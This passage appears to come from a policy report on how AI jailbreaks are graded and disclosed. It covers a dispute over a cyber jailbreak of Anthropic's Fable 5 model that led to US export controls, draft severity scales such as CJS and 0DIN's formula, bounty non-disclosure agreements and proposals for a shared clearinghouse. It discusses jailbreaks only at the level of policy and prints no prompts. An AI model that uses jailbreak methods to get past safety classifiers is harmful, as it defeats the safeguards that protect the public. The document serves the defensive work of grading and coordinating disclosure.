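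Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. She thought the government's response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Ben Hayum wrote in late June that the jailbreak's severity was still contested.

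The published evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. The two sides may also have been judging different things. Anthropic's tests assessed how dangerous the answers were, while an official could reasonably worry that a way past the safeguards might lead to more dangerous answers later.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, but this did not settle how serious the original jailbreak had been.

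### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a shared way to describe the severity of jailbreaks, and began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Under CJS, a reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

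| Axis | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

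The reviewer adds the scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The reviewer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the company could not block the jailbreak soon.

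Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw publicly disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe because the attacker would have gained a great deal. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero.

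| | CVSS 3.1, base score | CJS, draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as damage | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Help that an attacker could not get elsewhere |
| Calculation | Fixed formula | Sum of four scores, which reviewers may raise |
| Result | 0 to 10 | Five levels |
| Result if there is no such damage | 0 | CJS-0 |
| Effect of time | None | Falls as other tools improve, rises if the method spreads |

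CJS corrects the main fault of CVSS for jailbreaks because it accounts for what the model's answer lets someone do. But it covers only cybersecurity, so Ifeoma's jailbreak would have no CJS level.

If every company's model will help with the same attack, each company can score its own jailbreak low because capability gain is measured against other tools, even though attackers are getting real help. Adding the scores creates another problem, because a jailbreak that is public and easy but of little use can get the same total as one that greatly helps experts but is hard to find. Letting the reviewer raise the severity level reduces this problem but makes the result depend more on the reviewer.

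If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored low, perhaps zero, on capability gain. The scale Anthropic drafted therefore supports its side of the dispute. That is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon is helping to write it.

Discoverability also makes the severity level depend on what the finder does. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on that axis, but would score higher if the reporter posted it online. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding how quickly to respond, but it would be a poor basis for a bounty because it would pay less to people who reported privately.

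### Other severity scales

Hayum proposes a different set of axes for the US government: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the resulting material is, and "diffusion" means how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, measures whether the jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. A jailbreak that lasts through a long task could be much more useful to an attacker than one that yields a single answer.

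0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, takes a more mechanical approach. It calculates:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of the tested vendors, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works. Fidelity measures the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. Two people with the same test results would get the same score, an advantage over a scale that relies on judgement. But the formula has no term for how much damage the answers could do.

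These scales can rate the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's score rises with each additional vendor whose models the jailbreak works on. Under CJS, a reviewer might count those other vendors' models as tools the attacker already has and lower the score for capability gain. A company with both scores would need to know whether it was deciding how widely to send a warning or estimating how much extra harm its own model could cause.

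In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of its own framework. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a CVSS-style rating based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Because OpenAI is a member, this scale is the most likely to affect ChatGPT, though membership alone does not mean that OpenAI will publish its ratings. Like CJS, the framework concerns cybersecurity safeguards (Kumari, *Explained*).

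### Confidentiality agreements

A shared severity scale is of limited use to the public if nobody may discuss the jailbreaks. Participants in OpenAI's Bio Bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons has a comparable rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it as barring participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent.

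The case for nondisclosure agreements is strongest in biology. A working prompt can do harm at once, and its answers may stay dangerous long after the company has blocked it, because instructions for producing a pathogen would still work. An agreement also lets OpenAI show its test questions to outsiders without publishing them. Publication could help attackers and would spoil the questions for later tests.

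But these reasons apply to the prompts, questions and answers, and do not explain why a participant should never be able to say that a safeguard failed or how long the company took to repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. If ten testers defeated a safeguard and all ten had signed agreements, a government or customer might hear only that the company had invited outside experts to test it.

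NDAs may also put off good testers. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that users of the forum Hacker News mostly criticised the GPT-5.5 bounty, partly because participants would have no recourse if they thought OpenAI had wrongly rejected their work. Forum comments can't show how many capable people stayed away. OpenAI could make that easier to estimate by publishing how many people it accepted and how many jailbreaks they found.

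Anthropic accepts some jailbreak reports without an NDA. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Anyone may submit a jailbreak and tell other affected companies about it, and may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so a researcher who wants both a reward and the freedom to publish has no good option at either company.

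Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to political pressure after the shutdown. That is plausible, but stricter secrecy for biology could also be justified because biological instructions stay dangerous for longer than most exploits. This would not justify keeping every fact about a finding secret.

### Proposals for a shared clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports on behalf of many companies. It would accept reports all year, check who the finders are and grade every jailbreak by the same published rules. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the companies contribute to, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long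 fixes took.

Ifeoma would then need to make only one report. OpenAI would hear about her jailbreak on the same day as Google and Anthropic, and none of them could decide alone how serious it was or keep it secret indefinitely.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process. People who find flaws don't have to work out whom to contact, but the tool is at an early stage and companies can choose not to engage. Such a system will probably also provide little information about repairs, since CERT/CC's two notices on ChatGPT jailbreaks included little about what the companies had fixed.

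Hayum proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, run a permanent process to receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. They would also authorise public disclosure. The response would depend on their assessment and could range from an ordinary repair to cutting off public access. Under this process, officials would have had to test Amazon's claim on other models before deciding what to do about Fable 5.

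The government has powers that an independent body would lack, but those powers could discourage reporting. After June 2026, a researcher might hesitate to submit a minor jailbreak if officials could respond by shutting the model down. A researcher outside the United States might not want to give the NSA a working cyberattack prompt. An independent clearinghouse would be easier to trust on these points, but it would have a different weakness if most of its money came from the companies whose failures it graded.

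Either kind would hold a collection of working jailbreaks and dangerous answers that would be valuable to thieves. It would also need specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security to grade the reports.

Some improvements do not require a new institution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish its rules for grading jailbreaks and let an independent expert hear appeals. A developer would need a senior executive's approval to overrule the expert, and would include the decision in published totals. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already share information about jailbreaks under an existing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to use it more and to publish how often they do.
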